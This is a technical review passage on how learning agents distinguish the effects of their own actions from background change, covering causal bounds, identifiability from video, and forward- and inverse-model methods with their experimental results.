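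Under the loosest definition, an action has an effect if another action would have changed the outcome. By that definition, the action therefore has an effect in one world and not in the other, even though their logs are identical. Effects defined by averages are zero in both worlds and can be estimated. The same limit applies to dividing the state into endogenous and exogenous parts. A Markov decision process specifies only the probability of each next state, so the two worlds are the same process, and the lamp can be classed as exogenous in both.

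Even an unlimited log cannot show whether this is the XOR world, but a single counterfactual pair can. If the lamp differs between two runs with the same coin flip, one with a press and one without, this is the XOR world.

As with the lottery numbers, the distinction makes no difference to an agent that only has to choose its next action. It would matter if the agent later learned to see the coin, because the agent would then control the lamp completely in the XOR world and not at all in the other.

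### Interventions and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of causal question, which *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) lists as association, intervention and counterfactuals. For the lamp, an associational question is how often it is lit on trials when the agent has pressed. An interventional question is how often it would light if one made the agent press. A counterfactual question is whether, on a trial when the agent pressed and the lamp lit, it would have lit without the press. With positivity and unconfoundedness, a log is enough to answer the associational and interventional questions, but the coin example shows that it may not be enough to answer the counterfactual one.

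A theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates, generalizes this point. Among all possible causal models, those in which answers of a lower kind determine answers of a higher kind form a set of measure zero, just as isolated points take up none of a line's length. Such models need not be rare in practice, because engineers build some of them on purpose. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the example that interventional facts settle counterfactual ones when a model is fully deterministic, as many simulators and video games are.

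Where the counterfactual answer remains open, the log usually still narrows it down. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive limits for the probability that an outcome would occur with an action and would not occur without it. They call this the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. If the outcome occurs with probability p₁ after the action and p₀ without it, and there is no confounding, then

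max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

For the lamp, both probabilities are ½, so PNS lies between 0 and ½. It is 0 with the dummy button and ½ in the XOR world, where a press turns the lamp on in half the trials and off in the other half. Because the two worlds reach both limits, the range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

The bounds are more informative when the action changes the average. Suppose a door opens 80 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it and 30 per cent of the time when it does not. PNS then lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Dividing by 0.8 gives a probability between 0.625 and 0.875 that the push was necessary when the robot pushed and the door opened. So the door would probably have stayed shut without the push, although nobody can tell on which occasions. Tian and Pearl note that courts have used a similar argument, holding a party responsible if exposure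 to something more than doubled the risk of harm. Without confounding, the probability that the exposure was necessary for the harm must then exceed one half.

Further knowledge narrows the range. Tian and Pearl find their limits by searching all the ways the unseen outcomes could fit the data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of what causes what to rule out some of those ways.

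### Assumptions that close the gap

Three assumptions are strong enough to give an exact answer. One is determinism, which means that the same observation and action always lead to the same outcome. A single record of each action in a situation then reveals every individual effect there. This assumption can fail even in a world that follows strict laws, because variables hidden from the agent can make outcomes look random.

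Another is monotonicity, which means that the action can bring about the outcome but never prevent it, so pushing never keeps shut a door that would otherwise have opened. PNS is then exactly p₁ − p₀, or 0.5, and the probability that a successful push was necessary is 0.625.

The third is additive noise, which suits outcomes measured on a scale, such as position:

X′ = f(x, a) + U

U stands for everything that chance contributes, and it has the same value whichever action the agent takes. Subtracting one outcome from the other therefore cancels U, so the individual effect equals the average effect. Wilkins and Stathis make a closely related assumption, which they call parallel trends, that for a given observation the background change is the same whatever the agent does. This can fail when, for example, an agent steps forward into a space that may be blocked, because chance then decides whether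 the step works at all.

The lamp's log rules out determinism, because the same action leads to different outcomes. The log is compatible with both monotonicity and additive noise, and under either assumption, the average effect of zero means that the button never does anything. Someone who made either assumption in the XOR world would therefore be wrong on every trial, and nothing in the log would reveal the error.

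A log from a different agent could reveal it, however. Suppose another agent in the XOR world can see the coin, which the recorder does not capture, and always presses when N = 0 and never when N = 1. The lamp then lights on every trial. This log is confounded and, taken alone, fits a lamp that is always on. But when someone presses or refrains at random, the lamp lights only half the time. Tian and Pearl give a lower limit for the probability that a press was necessary when the lamp lit, using both sources:

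(P(lit) − P(lit if nobody presses)) / P(pressed and lit) = (1 − ½) / ½ = 1

Each of the second agent's presses was therefore necessary. The combination also rules out monotonicity, under which the lamp could never light more often than it does when someone always presses. So although hidden information biases the estimate of an average effect, it can help identify individual effects if a randomised log is also available.

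### Video without the actions

Without a record of the actions, even their average effects are in doubt. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a film of a television whose channel changes from time to time. The set may be faulty, or someone out of view may be using a remote control. If the channel changes in 30 per cent of minutes, a viewer may be pressing the button in 30 per cent of minutes, if the button always works, or in 60 per cent, if it works half the time, or there may be no viewer. Schur proves that, in general, video of a single person's behaviour does not determine which combination of choices and effects produced it.

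Video can still help an agent learn to act. Misra and colleagues study a two-stage procedure in which a computer first uses video to learn an encoder, a function that assigns each frame one of a limited number of codes. The computer then freezes the encoder, and an agent learns a task by trial and error while seeing only the codes. They prove that two common training methods find the right states from a manageable amount of video when there is no exogenous state, only noise that is independent from frame to frame.

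One of these methods is forward modelling, in which the encoder must retain whatever helps predict a later frame, here without the action as an input. The other is temporal contrastive learning, in which a model classifies whether the second of two frames followed the first or comes from another video. The proof requires that the videos cover every state the agent could reach, that the people in them ignore noise, and that any two states lead to different futures. If two states led to the same future, the encoder would not need to separate them to predict it.

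The result changes when the background changes on its own. Misra and colleagues describe a square array of identical mazes, each with a figure moving around in it. The agent will control the figure in only one of them. Nothing in the video shows which one, so an encoder must track all the figures to be useful in every case. If there are nine mazes with 25 cells each, the agent's own maze has only 25 states, but the whole picture has 25⁹, or about 3.8 trillion.

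The proof uses a simpler world that works like a row of lights. Each light starts on or off with equal probability, and there is a single step before the reward. The agent controls one light, which it can flip or leave alone, and earns a reward of 1 if that light ends up on. Every other light flips by itself with probability 1/3. The person in the videos also chose "flip" a third of the time, so all the lights behave alike, and the videos have the same distribution whichever light the agent controls.

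With 25 lights there are about 33.6 million combinations. The theorem implies that any encoder with up to half that many codes will leave the agent more than 0.01 short of the best reward in at least one of the 25 possible worlds. Neither more video nor more practice with the frozen codes helps. This guaranteed loss is small, but an encoder with far fewer codes can lose much more. For example, an encoder with two codes could record the state of one light. An agent that controlled that light would do perfectly, but in the other 24 worlds the agent would have to guess and would earn ½ on average. If the actions are recorded, an algorithm can learn these worlds from an amount of data that grows only polynomially.

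In this theorem, an encoder is "compact" if it uses few distinct codes, however long each code is. A list of 25 ones and zeros is short, but it distinguishes all 33.6 million combinations, so the theorem does not exclude it. An agent given this list could act to find out which entry it controls. The theorem does exclude an encoder that has already learned from video alone to discard the other lights. The theorem does not apply if the agent keeps training the encoder once it can act, because the agent then has action-labelled data.

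The theorem shows that some worlds are this hard, but others may be easier. Misra and colleagues suggest that an encoder with limited capacity may still pick out the agent if the agent's state improves prediction of the next frame more than any other information of similar size. In a street scene, for example, memorising every passer-by could exceed the encoder's capacity, while following the agent would improve the prediction using little of it. They expect the same of many 3D games, in which the player's action changes most of the picture. The identical mazes are hard because the agent does not stand out.

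### Moving diamonds

Misra and colleagues tested the theory in a simple navigation task, GridWorld, and in two tasks from the shooting game ViZDoom. In GridWorld, the agent has 12 steps to reach a yellow key on a 12-by-12 grid by moving forward or turning, and it sees only the area around it. For the exogenous state, they drew ten coloured diamonds over the picture, which started each episode with random colours and positions and then followed fixed paths.

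They compared ACRO with encoders trained on video. ACRO uses action labels to train an encoder to infer the agent's action from two observations some steps apart. The diamonds' movements do not help the encoder infer the action, so it can ignore them. After training, they froze each encoder and measured how well an agent could learn the task with it.

Without diamonds, both forward modelling and temporal contrastive learning worked in all three tasks. With moving diamonds, forward modelling still worked, though much less well in GridWorld, and temporal contrastive learning failed completely. Misra and colleagues suggest that the contrastive model could tell whether two frames belonged together just by tracking a diamond's path. When they reconstructed pictures from the codes, the contrastive encoder's pictures showed the diamonds but lacked important information about the agent's state, which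 the pictures from forward modelling still contained.

A further comparison indicates that the problem is the diamonds' continuity over time rather than the clutter. Adding more diamonds only slightly reduced the performance of forward modelling and ACRO when the diamonds took new random colours and positions in every frame. When the diamonds moved along paths, more or larger ones sharply reduced forward modelling's performance, while ACRO's fell much less. ACRO did best in every task.

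These results fit the theory, but they do not demonstrate the impossibility it describes. A red triangle among coloured diamonds is easier to single out than one maze among identical ones, and forward modelling partly succeeded. The experiments show that a method's training objective matters even when the video is the same, since the contrastive encoder lost information that the forward model kept.

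### What extra structure can recover

Later work has looked for conditions under which video does determine what the agent controls. The simplest is that nothing in the background is random. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) considers a deterministic world, in which the current observation and the action fix the next observation. Under suitable conditions, a model that infers a code for each transition recovers the true actions, apart from their names. One condition is that different actions always have different effects. This fails when an agent stands against a wall, because pushing and staying still have the same effect. The person in the video must also vary their actions in the same situation, because otherwise a model could predict the next frame without inferring any action. The result also doesn't cover the faulty television, which cannot occur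 in a deterministic world.

Another approach allows a random background but compares agents with different policies. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) uses the setting of Misra and colleagues' negative result, but assumes separate videos of two such agents. In the row of lights, suppose one player flips the controlled light a third of the time and another flips it half the time. The lights that neither player controls flip a third of the time in both sets of videos, so only the controlled light flips at a different rate in each set.

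Levine and colleagues' algorithm, CRAFT, trains a model to estimate which agent two successive frames came from. The model gives similar estimates for transitions between the same pair of controllable states, so these transitions form clusters. Every episode begins in the same controllable state. From there, CRAFT uses the clusters to identify the states that can follow at each step. Levine and colleagues prove that the amount of video CRAFT needs depends on the number of controllable states and not on the size of the background.

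The test used a sequence of 30 steps in which the agent sets one bit. Each observation contains 128 bits in an order that differs from step to step. One is the agent's bit, and each of the others is the agent's bit combined by XOR with a background bit. The algorithm has to find the agent's bit at every step. One agent chose its bit at random, and the other left its bit unchanged three times out of four. The table shows the average accuracy for each agent by number of recorded episodes.

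| Method | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 5,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 86.4% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| Guess the agent from one frame | 67.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Guess the agent from two frames | 87.4% | 86.1% | 82.1% |

The two-frame method gets worse with more data, probably because of a decoy. One background bit never changes during an episode, so the observed bit that contains it flips exactly when the agent's bit does. This observed bit is about as good a clue to which agent is acting as the agent's bit, but its value carries no information about the agent's bit. CRAFT avoids the decoy by working forward from the known starting state.

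The guarantee holds only if the agents' actions have deterministic effects, the two policies differ in every state, and both agents ignore the background. The bound on the data required grows with the fourth power of 1/α, where α measures how much the policies differ, so halving α multiplies the bound by at least 16. Levine and colleagues remark that violating the background condition could sometimes be useful. If expert drivers react to traffic lights, for example, a representation that includes the lights may be better for driving, even though drivers do not control them.

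Schur uses differences between people to recover the actions and their effects as well as the controllable state. If a television changes channel equally often whoever is watching, the natural explanation is that the set is changing the channel by itself. If the rate depends on who is watching, the viewers' choices must be responsible, provided that a viewer's identity affects the channel only through those choices. That assumption fails if the viewers own different televisions, because the owner of a faulty set would look like someone who keeps pressing the button.

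Formally, the distribution of next observations o′ for viewer e, given the current observation o, is a mixture:

p(o′ | o, e) = sum over actions a of p(o′ | o, a) · πₑ(a | o)

The effects p(o′ | o, a) are the same for everyone, and only the weights πₑ differ. Many combinations of effects and weights can produce the same mixtures, so Schur selects the one whose effects are least spread out. This combination is the true one if the number of actions is known and the viewers' policies are diverse enough.

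That last condition is demanding. With only two actions, pressing and not pressing, it requires one viewer who never presses in the given situation and another who always does. Suppose instead that there are only two viewers, and the channel changes in 10 per cent of minutes for one and 40 per cent for the other. The least spread-out explanation is that the set changes by itself 10 per cent of the time and that pressing raises this to 40 per cent. But the button may always work, with one viewer pressing it in 10 per cent of minutes and the other in 40 per cent.

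Even when the method succeeds, it cannot tell which recovered action is "press" and which is "do nothing". Schur shows that a small amount of action-labelled data is enough to identify them, if the effects vary continuously from one situation to the next and no two actions ever have the same effect. Labels can also help keep background changes out of the inferred actions. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, in a simplified linear model, training on video alone lets these changes in, while training with some true actions encourages the model to infer the same action whatever the background.

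## Forward models that compare acting with a baseline

When a log includes the actions, an agent can train a forward model to predict how its observation will change after each one, then subtract a baseline prediction. Wilkins and Stathis use the model's prediction for the null action as the baseline, while Corcoll and colleagues use the prediction of a second part of their network that does not receive the action.

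### One network, two queries

Wilkins and Stathis train a single network, f(x, a), to predict the change in the observation. After each step, their algorithm computes three quantities:

total change = x′ − x

estimated background change = f(x, ∅)

estimated controlled effect = f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)

It then adjusts the network so that the two estimates add up to the total change. This looks as if it trains the network to separate the two parts, but the null-action terms cancel:

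loss = ([f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)] + f(x, ∅) − [x′ − x])² = (f(x, a) − [x′ − x])²

Training reduces to ordinary regression on the action the agent took, so deleting f(x, ∅) from the training loop would produce the same network. The separation comes from running the trained network a second time with the null action as input.

This second query avoids the comparator's mistake of treating the predictable spider's steps like the agent's own. The spider's step appears in both f(x, a) and f(x, ∅), so subtracting one from the other removes it from the controlled effect and leaves it in the background change. RunBot's designers treated the prediction error as the external part of the change, whereas Wilkins and Stathis treat it as a fault of the model and try to minimize it.

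### When the second query goes wrong

The network learns f(x, ∅) only from steps where the agent did nothing. Suppose these make up 1 per cent of steps, and the network's predictions for them are wrong by half a cell. The mean squared error rises by only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, but the estimated controlled effect of every other action is wrong by half a cell. The estimated background change is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two still add up to the correct total.

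The estimates are also noisier when the agent rarely takes the null action. Suppose an agent visits the same situation 10,000 times and the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. If it stays 2,000 times and makes each of four moves 2,000 times, the estimated effect of a move relative to staying has a standard error of about 0.03. If it stays only 100 times and divides the other visits equally among the four moves, the standard error is about 0.10.

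A neural network can partly make up for missing records by extrapolating from similar situations, and Wilkins and Stathis rely on this. Extrapolation should work well if the background behaves similarly wherever the agent is, but it is riskier if the agent does nothing only in special circumstances. For example, a robot that stands still only on level floor gives the network no evidence of how far it would slide on a slope. A designer who controls the behaviour policy can avoid the problem by making the robot stop at random moments.

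Plenty of data for every action may not be enough, because a network can predict well while making little use of the action. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) tested this in a world model that predicts latent representations, using counterfactual pairs from a simulator. It focused on the third of cases in which changing the action made the most visible difference. The model's predictions changed too little when the action changed. They changed much more when the encoded starting state was shifted in a random direction by a distance equal to the action change's true effect. In a model like this, f(x, a) − f(x, ∅) would understate the controlled effect and assign the rest to the background.

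Prediction error barely revealed the problem. Over four training runs, the model that received actions did not consistently predict better than a matched model without them. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) found a related fault in a model of Reacher, a simulated arm. For one recorded movement, the researchers kept the start and outcome fixed, searched for alternative actions, and found a sequence that gave a much lower prediction error than the actions the arm had performed.

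The second query also depends on the parallel-trends assumption, under which the background change after a given observation is the same whatever the agent does. This lets Wilkins and Stathis use the times the agent did nothing to estimate what would have happened without the action at the times it acted. Suppose a drone increases its thrust only when it feels a gust, and the log's only observations are images that don't show the wind. Each gust pushes the drone back one metre and the extra thrust pushes it forward one metre. The log then shows no movement whether or not the drone added thrust, so the estimated effect of thrust is zero rather than one metre. The error arises because the network learned how the drone drifts without extra thrust from calm air, but its prediction is applied to moments when a gust was blowing.

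### A cart, a chicken and a rotating platform

Wilkins and Stathis tested their method in three simulated worlds. In Cartpole, a pole balances on a cart that moves along a track, and the agent can push the cart left or right or apply no force. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Graphs of the actual and estimated effects over time show that the method recovered both the agent's effects and the background effects. Unlike RunBot's forward model, it assigned the constant pull of gravity to the background.

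The Cartpole results also show that a one-step effect leaves out the delayed results of an action. In this simulator, a push changes the velocities immediately but the position only at a later step. The method counts that later movement as background change, because the cart would have kept rolling if the agent had done nothing. Wilkins and Stathis list velocities produced by earlier actions among the causes of background change.

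In the Atari game Freeway, the agent is a chicken that can move forward, move back or stay still while cars drive past. The network receives images, so each estimated effect is also an image. In the published example, the chicken's movement appears in the controlled effect and the cars appear in the background change. The network marks the pixels that depend on the action, which in this game lie around the chicken, but it has no concept of a chicken or a body.

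The third world imitates experiments in which neuroscientists placed an ape on a rotating platform and found that neurons that respond to head movement distinguished movements the ape made from those the platform imposed. The simulated agent can turn its view left or right, or keep it still, in a scene with moving cubes. Without the platform, the estimated controlled effect highlights vertical edges, which shift when the view turns sideways. The estimated background change highlights horizontal edges on the cubes, which are moving up and down relative to the view.

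The harder version adds a platform that rotates at random and also turns the view. In the published example, the agent and the platform turn in opposite directions, so the view changes little overall. The network still estimates a clear controlled effect and a clear background change, which cancel when added.

However, the platform's colour indicated which way it was about to turn, a cue Wilkins and Stathis say they added to reduce uncertainty. Without a cue like this, f(x, ∅) would have been an average of two pictures, one shifted left and one shifted right, and subtraction could not have recovered the platform's actual movement from it.

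The main text reports no error scores for any of these experiments. It provides curves to compare for Cartpole and a few example images for Freeway and the platform. The pictures show that the method can separate the two parts, even when they cancel, but not how often it fails or how large its errors are. There is also no comparison with another method.

### A branch without the action

The Controlled Effect Network, or CEN, learns its baseline during training. An encoder turns the picture x into a latent representation, which goes to two branches. The normal branch receives only this representation, and the controlled branch receives the action as well. A shared decoder turns the output of each branch into a picture of a predicted change. If e is the actual change, x′ − x, and n and c are the two predictions, Corcoll and colleagues minimise

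loss = (c + n − e)² + α(n − e)²

averaged over pixels and examples. The first term makes the two branches add up to the actual change. The second makes the normal branch predict as much of that change as it can without the action, and the weight α sets how much this counts.

One can work out what the branches should learn by considering a single observation x. Let π(a) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a there, μ(a) the average change after a, and m the average change over all actions, each weighted by π(a). Apart from noise that no prediction can remove, the expected loss is

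sum over a of π(a) · (c(a) + n − μ(a))² + α(n − m)²

Whatever n is, the controlled branch can bring the first part to zero by setting c(a) = μ(a) − n. The second part is then smallest when n = m. In the notation used earlier, the solution is

normal branch = E[e|x]

controlled branch = E[e|x, a] − E[e|x]

Any positive α gives this result. If α is zero, n can take any value, and the split is as arbitrary as it was when any function g(x) could move between the parts. The second term of the loss therefore removes this arbitrariness, as the null action does for Wilkins and Stathis.

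The normal branch always has some prediction error if the action affects the outcome. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves a similar result for models that predict probabilities. Without the action as an input, such a model cannot match the outcomes of each action, however well it predicts their mixture. CEN uses this limitation by leaving whatever the normal branch cannot predict to the controlled branch.

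### The same box under two policies

Corcoll and colleagues define the normal outcome as an unweighted average over the available actions, but the loss produces E[e|x], an average weighted by how often the agent took each action while collecting the data. The two averages are equal only if the agent took all its actions equally often.

Suppose the agent again stands just to the left of the box, which moves one cell only if the agent goes right. The table gives the solution for the box's movement, in cells, under two behaviour policies.

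| How often the agent goes right | Normal branch | Controlled branch for "right" | Controlled branch for "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 5 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

The physics is the same in both rows. An agent that usually pushes the box seems to have little effect when it pushes and a large effect when it doesn't. If it always pushed, the normal branch would predict the whole movement, and the controlled effect of pushing would be zero. The method of Wilkins and Stathis would also fail in that case, as it would for the robot that never stood still on the walkway.

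In both rows, the value for "right" is one cell higher than the value for "stay". Subtracting the controlled branch's output for the null action from its output for another action therefore gives the same answer as Wilkins and Stathis's method. This lets a user of CEN change the baseline after training, as long as the agent did nothing often enough in the data.

Corcoll and colleagues acknowledge that CEN needs varied data for each action, ideally from a random policy. They trained it on 500,000 randomly chosen steps for their main tests, so the dependence on policy should have done little harm in those tests. The dependence matters more when an agent trains CEN on its own increasingly skilled behaviour.

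### Why a small weight worked best

In theory, the size of α makes no difference as long as it is positive, but in practice it affected the results. Corcoll and colleagues used α = 0.01, and tried values from 0.01 to 20 in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The results got worse as α increased on steps where the agent controlled nothing, but did not visibly change on steps where it controlled something. Example images showed the controlled branch removing pixels that the normal branch had wrongly added. Corcoll and colleagues suggest that a large α forces the normal branch to predict too much of what the agent controls.

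The exact solution shows why this could happen. Suppose the agent stands on open floor and chooses each of its five actions equally often. The average next picture shows a fifth of an agent in its own cell and a fifth in each of the four neighbouring cells. If the agent then moves right, the controlled branch must remove these faint copies from the cells the agent did not enter. Its output is therefore nonzero in five cells, although only two have changed, and it is also nonzero in all five if the agent stays put and none has changed.

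Corcoll and colleagues turned the controlled branch's output into a mask by marking pixels whose predicted effect exceeded 0.01. The faint copies would easily exceed this threshold. They scored each mask against the true one with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when pixels are missed or wrongly marked. For the move to the right, the exact solution would score 2 × 2/(2 × 2 + 3) ≈ 0.57, even though it minimises the loss.

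Corcoll and colleagues report accurate masks, so their trained networks presumably did not reach this solution, which is easy to miss when α is small. If the normal branch predicts 0 in a neighbouring cell where it should predict 0.2, the loss rises by only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 with α = 0.01, but by 0.8 with α = 20. So the setting that gave the best masks apparently enforced the definition only weakly. They could not drop the second term, because they also found that α helped the branches agree on uncertain futures, which seemed critical when objects moved at random.

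They acknowledge that an average of several outcomes may describe a world that could never exist, and suggest that the most common outcome would be more realistic. Their test in Montezuma's Revenge already used this baseline. To compute the true mask, they saved the state of the game, tried every action from there, and treated the most common result as normal. They therefore trained CEN with the average outcome as its baseline but tested it against the most common one.

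### Results in four games

Three of the four test worlds are small grids. In Spiders, the agent shares an arena with a spider that moves at random. In Clusters, it pushes coloured boxes towards blocks of the same colour. In Lights, it presses buttons that switch on lights some distance away. The fourth world is Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must avoid a moving skull.

Corcoll and colleagues compared CEN's masks with those of the Attentive Dynamics Model (ADM), which infers the agent's action from small patches of two successive pictures. ADM inferred the action correctly about 88 per cent of the time, but its masks covered the controlled pixels poorly. CEN's masks were accurate in Spiders and also marked boxes and distant lights. In Montezuma's Revenge, CEN's score on steps where the agent controlled nothing fell during training because the network began to mark a few pixels. Corcoll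 and colleagues attribute the fall to the harshness of F1, which drops from perfect to zero if the true mask is empty and one pixel is wrongly marked. The faint copies in the exact solution could also contribute.

To test whether the masks retained the right information, they then hid everything outside the mask and trained a probe to tell how each object had changed. In a second test, the probe used the latent representation from CEN's controlled branch, and they compared the results with those from an inverse model's representation. The table shows the average F1 scores over three training runs. A lower score is better for the spider and the skull, which the agent does not control.

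| World and object | CEN mask | ADM mask | CEN representation | Inverse model representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders: agent | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Spiders: spider (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Clusters: agent | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Clusters: box | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Lights: agent | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Lights: button | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
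| Lights: light | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: agent | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: skull (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The mask worked most clearly in Spiders, where it kept everything about the agent's movement and hid most of the spider's. Without a mask, the probe scored 1.00 for both. The mask scores for Clusters are much less certain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of ±0.41 for the agent and ±0.37 for the box. The skull's representation score is high because the skull stops only when the agent dies, so the agent's position reveals when the skull has stopped. Without those steps, the score falls to about 0.35 for both methods.

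The comparison with the inverse model favours CEN less than it appears to, because CEN's controlled branch receives the action as an input, and the action largely determines how the agent moves. The inverse model matched CEN on buttons and lights and came close on the agent in Montezuma's Revenge. Its largest deficits were on the agent in Spiders and on the agent and boxes in Clusters.

Corcoll and colleagues checked how much this helps by testing a CEN with random weights. In Clusters, it scored 0.95 for the agent and 0.84 for the box, well above the trained inverse model on the agent and somewhat above it on the box. Training raised these scores by only 0.02 and 0.11. It helped much more in Spiders, where the agent's score rose from 0.56 to 0.97, and for the lights, whose score rose from 0.56 to 1.00. The evidence for what CEN learns is therefore strongest when the background moves or the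 effect is far from the agent.

### A reward for finding new effects

An agent that rarely receives rewards may learn faster with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment* (Mohamed, 2021) uses a bonus taken from part of an earlier method, Never Give Up. The agent stores a latent representation of each situation it meets during an episode and receives a larger bonus when a new representation is far from those already stored. Never Give Up gets its representations from an inverse model. Mohamed replaced them with representations from CEN's controlled branch and compared both versions with an agent that received no bonus.

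In the Key-Door task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square. Both versions with a bonus learned this in fewer than a million steps, while the agent without one needed more than six million. CEN and the inverse model performed almost the same.

The agent with CEN far outperformed the agent with the inverse model in a version of Clusters that gave a reward only after the agent had pushed every box of one colour into place. The reward was equal to the number of boxes. After four million steps, the agent with CEN scored about 4 and the agent with the inverse model about 0.5. Their best scores were about 5 and 1, and the agent without a bonus failed to learn the task. The inverse model inferred actions with about 90 per cent accuracy, so poor training does not explain its low score. Mohamed explains that the model needs to represent only the agent's position to infer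 actions. Different boxes then look alike in memory, and the bonus for moving a box fades after the first one.

In an empty grid without rewards, the agent with CEN spread its visits fairly evenly. The agent with the inverse model stayed near walls and corners, where several actions have the same result, so the action is hard to infer. Mohamed suggests that the inverse model gives these places unusually distinct representations, which lead to a larger bonus.

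The Clusters result is strong evidence that the choice of representation matters, although it comes from three training runs in one game. It does not show how much of the benefit came from training CEN to separate effects, because Mohamed did not test an untrained controlled branch as a source of bonuses. Even an untrained branch represents the action and much of the boxes' movement. CEN also learned from the agents' own behaviour, so as an agent learned to push boxes, pushing became more normal and its measured effect should have shrunk. Mohamed notes that data from a trained policy are less varied and suggests changing the policy to collect more diverse observations.

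### Effects as goals

CEHRL (Controlled Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning) came before CEN and computes its baseline more directly. Corcoll and Vicente train an ordinary forward model to predict the total change after each action. They then run the model for every available action, round the predictions to whole numbers and subtract the most common one. Unlike CEN's baseline, this one does not depend on how often the agent took each action, as long as the model accurately predicts the change after every action.

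The method is easier to apply because the agent receives a list of objects and their properties instead of an image. Corcoll and Vicente also assume that actions are discrete and that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. If outcomes could take any value, the predictions might all differ, and "the most common outcome" would mean little without the rounding.

CEHRL then uses the controlled effects as goals. A generative model learns which effects the agent has produced and proposes them again. A policy learns which actions achieve a proposed effect, and receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds. If it produces some other effect, the agent also stores the attempt as a success at producing that effect. Pursuing random effects instead of taking random actions lets the agent build on what it has already learned. For example, once it can pick up a ball, it is more likely to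 discover that the ball fits into a chest.

Corcoll and Vicente tested this in a grid with a ball, a chest, a target square and a "demon" that moves independently. In 500,000 steps, an agent that pursued random effects produced the more complicated ones almost three times as often as an agent that took random actions. Learning to produce all the effects took six hours. CEHRL then learned each of three tasks in about half an hour, including one that required putting the ball in the chest before going to the target. A standard reinforcement learning agent took five hours to learn the two easier tasks and never learned the ball-and-chest task. CEHRL's longer preparation is therefore worthwhile when there are several tasks or a hard one.

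A further experiment tested whether subtracting the baseline helped an agent learn to pick up a ball. One version of the agent used controlled effects as its goals, and another used total changes, which included the demons' movements. When the demons stood still, using total changes was more efficient because it did not require training a forward model. When the demons moved, the agent that used total changes did worse as their number increased, and with two or three it did not learn the task. The agent that used controlled effects performed about equally well regardless of how many moving demons there were.

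This is more direct evidence than a comparison of masks that the separation is useful, since the two agents differed mainly in whether they subtracted the baseline. But the demons moved regularly, along a line or in a circle, so their movement was the same under every action and the subtraction could remove it exactly. Corcoll and Vicente also point out that some effects need outside help, such as moving a box that is too heavy for one agent. A method that only looks for what an agent controls by itself may miss these effects.

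### From average effects to a single occasion

When part of the background is random, f(x, a) − f(x, ∅) gives only an average effect. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes what a model that predicts video from a car would need to work out what would have happened on a particular occasion if the car had acted differently. A direct prediction uses the alternative action and what the car had recorded up to that point. A counterfactual prediction also uses what happened next, so that the other road users move as they really did. To make one, the model must infer the state of the world from the whole recording, replace the car's action, and predict again from that state.

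*WhatIf* (2026), which models robots that handle objects, starts from the actual outcome and adds the difference between two predictions:

outcome under a′ = actual outcome + (prediction for a′ − prediction for a)

Any error that the two predictions share cancels out. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 3 metres if the agent rows and drift 1 metre if it does not. The agent rows, but a gust holds the boat back and it travels only 2.5 metres. The formula gives 2.5 + (1 − 3) = 0.5 metres for not rowing, while the direct prediction is still 1 metre. The formula is correct if the gust would have shortened the boat's travel by half a metre either way. If the boat fell short because an oar slipped, the direct prediction is better, because the oar would not have slipped if the agent had not rowed.

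## Models that infer the action from its consequences

A forward model has to predict the whole next picture before anyone can subtract the background from it. An inverse model has an easier job, because it predicts only the action. An encoder f turns each picture into a code, and a second network estimates the action from the codes before and after it. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

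loss = −log P(a | f(x), f(x′))

where P is the probability that the second network gives to the action the agent took. In the grid world, the agent's change of position gives the action away, so the encoder has to record that position. The spider moves in the same way whatever the agent does, so recording it does not improve the guess.

This argument doesn't guarantee that the code excludes the spider, since an encoder that copied the entire picture would also reach the lowest possible loss. The code may also leave out some of an action's effects, because the encoder needs only enough of them to identify the action.

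### Curiosity and novelty

An exploration bonus can also reward an agent for whatever its forward model predicts badly. But the agent may then watch leaves in a breeze forever, because their movements never become predictable. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by training a code with an inverse model and making the forward model predict the code of the next picture instead of the picture itself. The bonus is proportional to the squared error of that prediction, so the agent gets no bonus for the leaves' movements if the code omits them.

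They want the code to include everything the agent controls, as well as things it doesn't control that can affect it, such as another driver's car. Their training objective guarantees neither. The other car helps the model infer the agent's action only when it obstructs the agent's movement, so training does little to make the encoder record a car that is still approaching.

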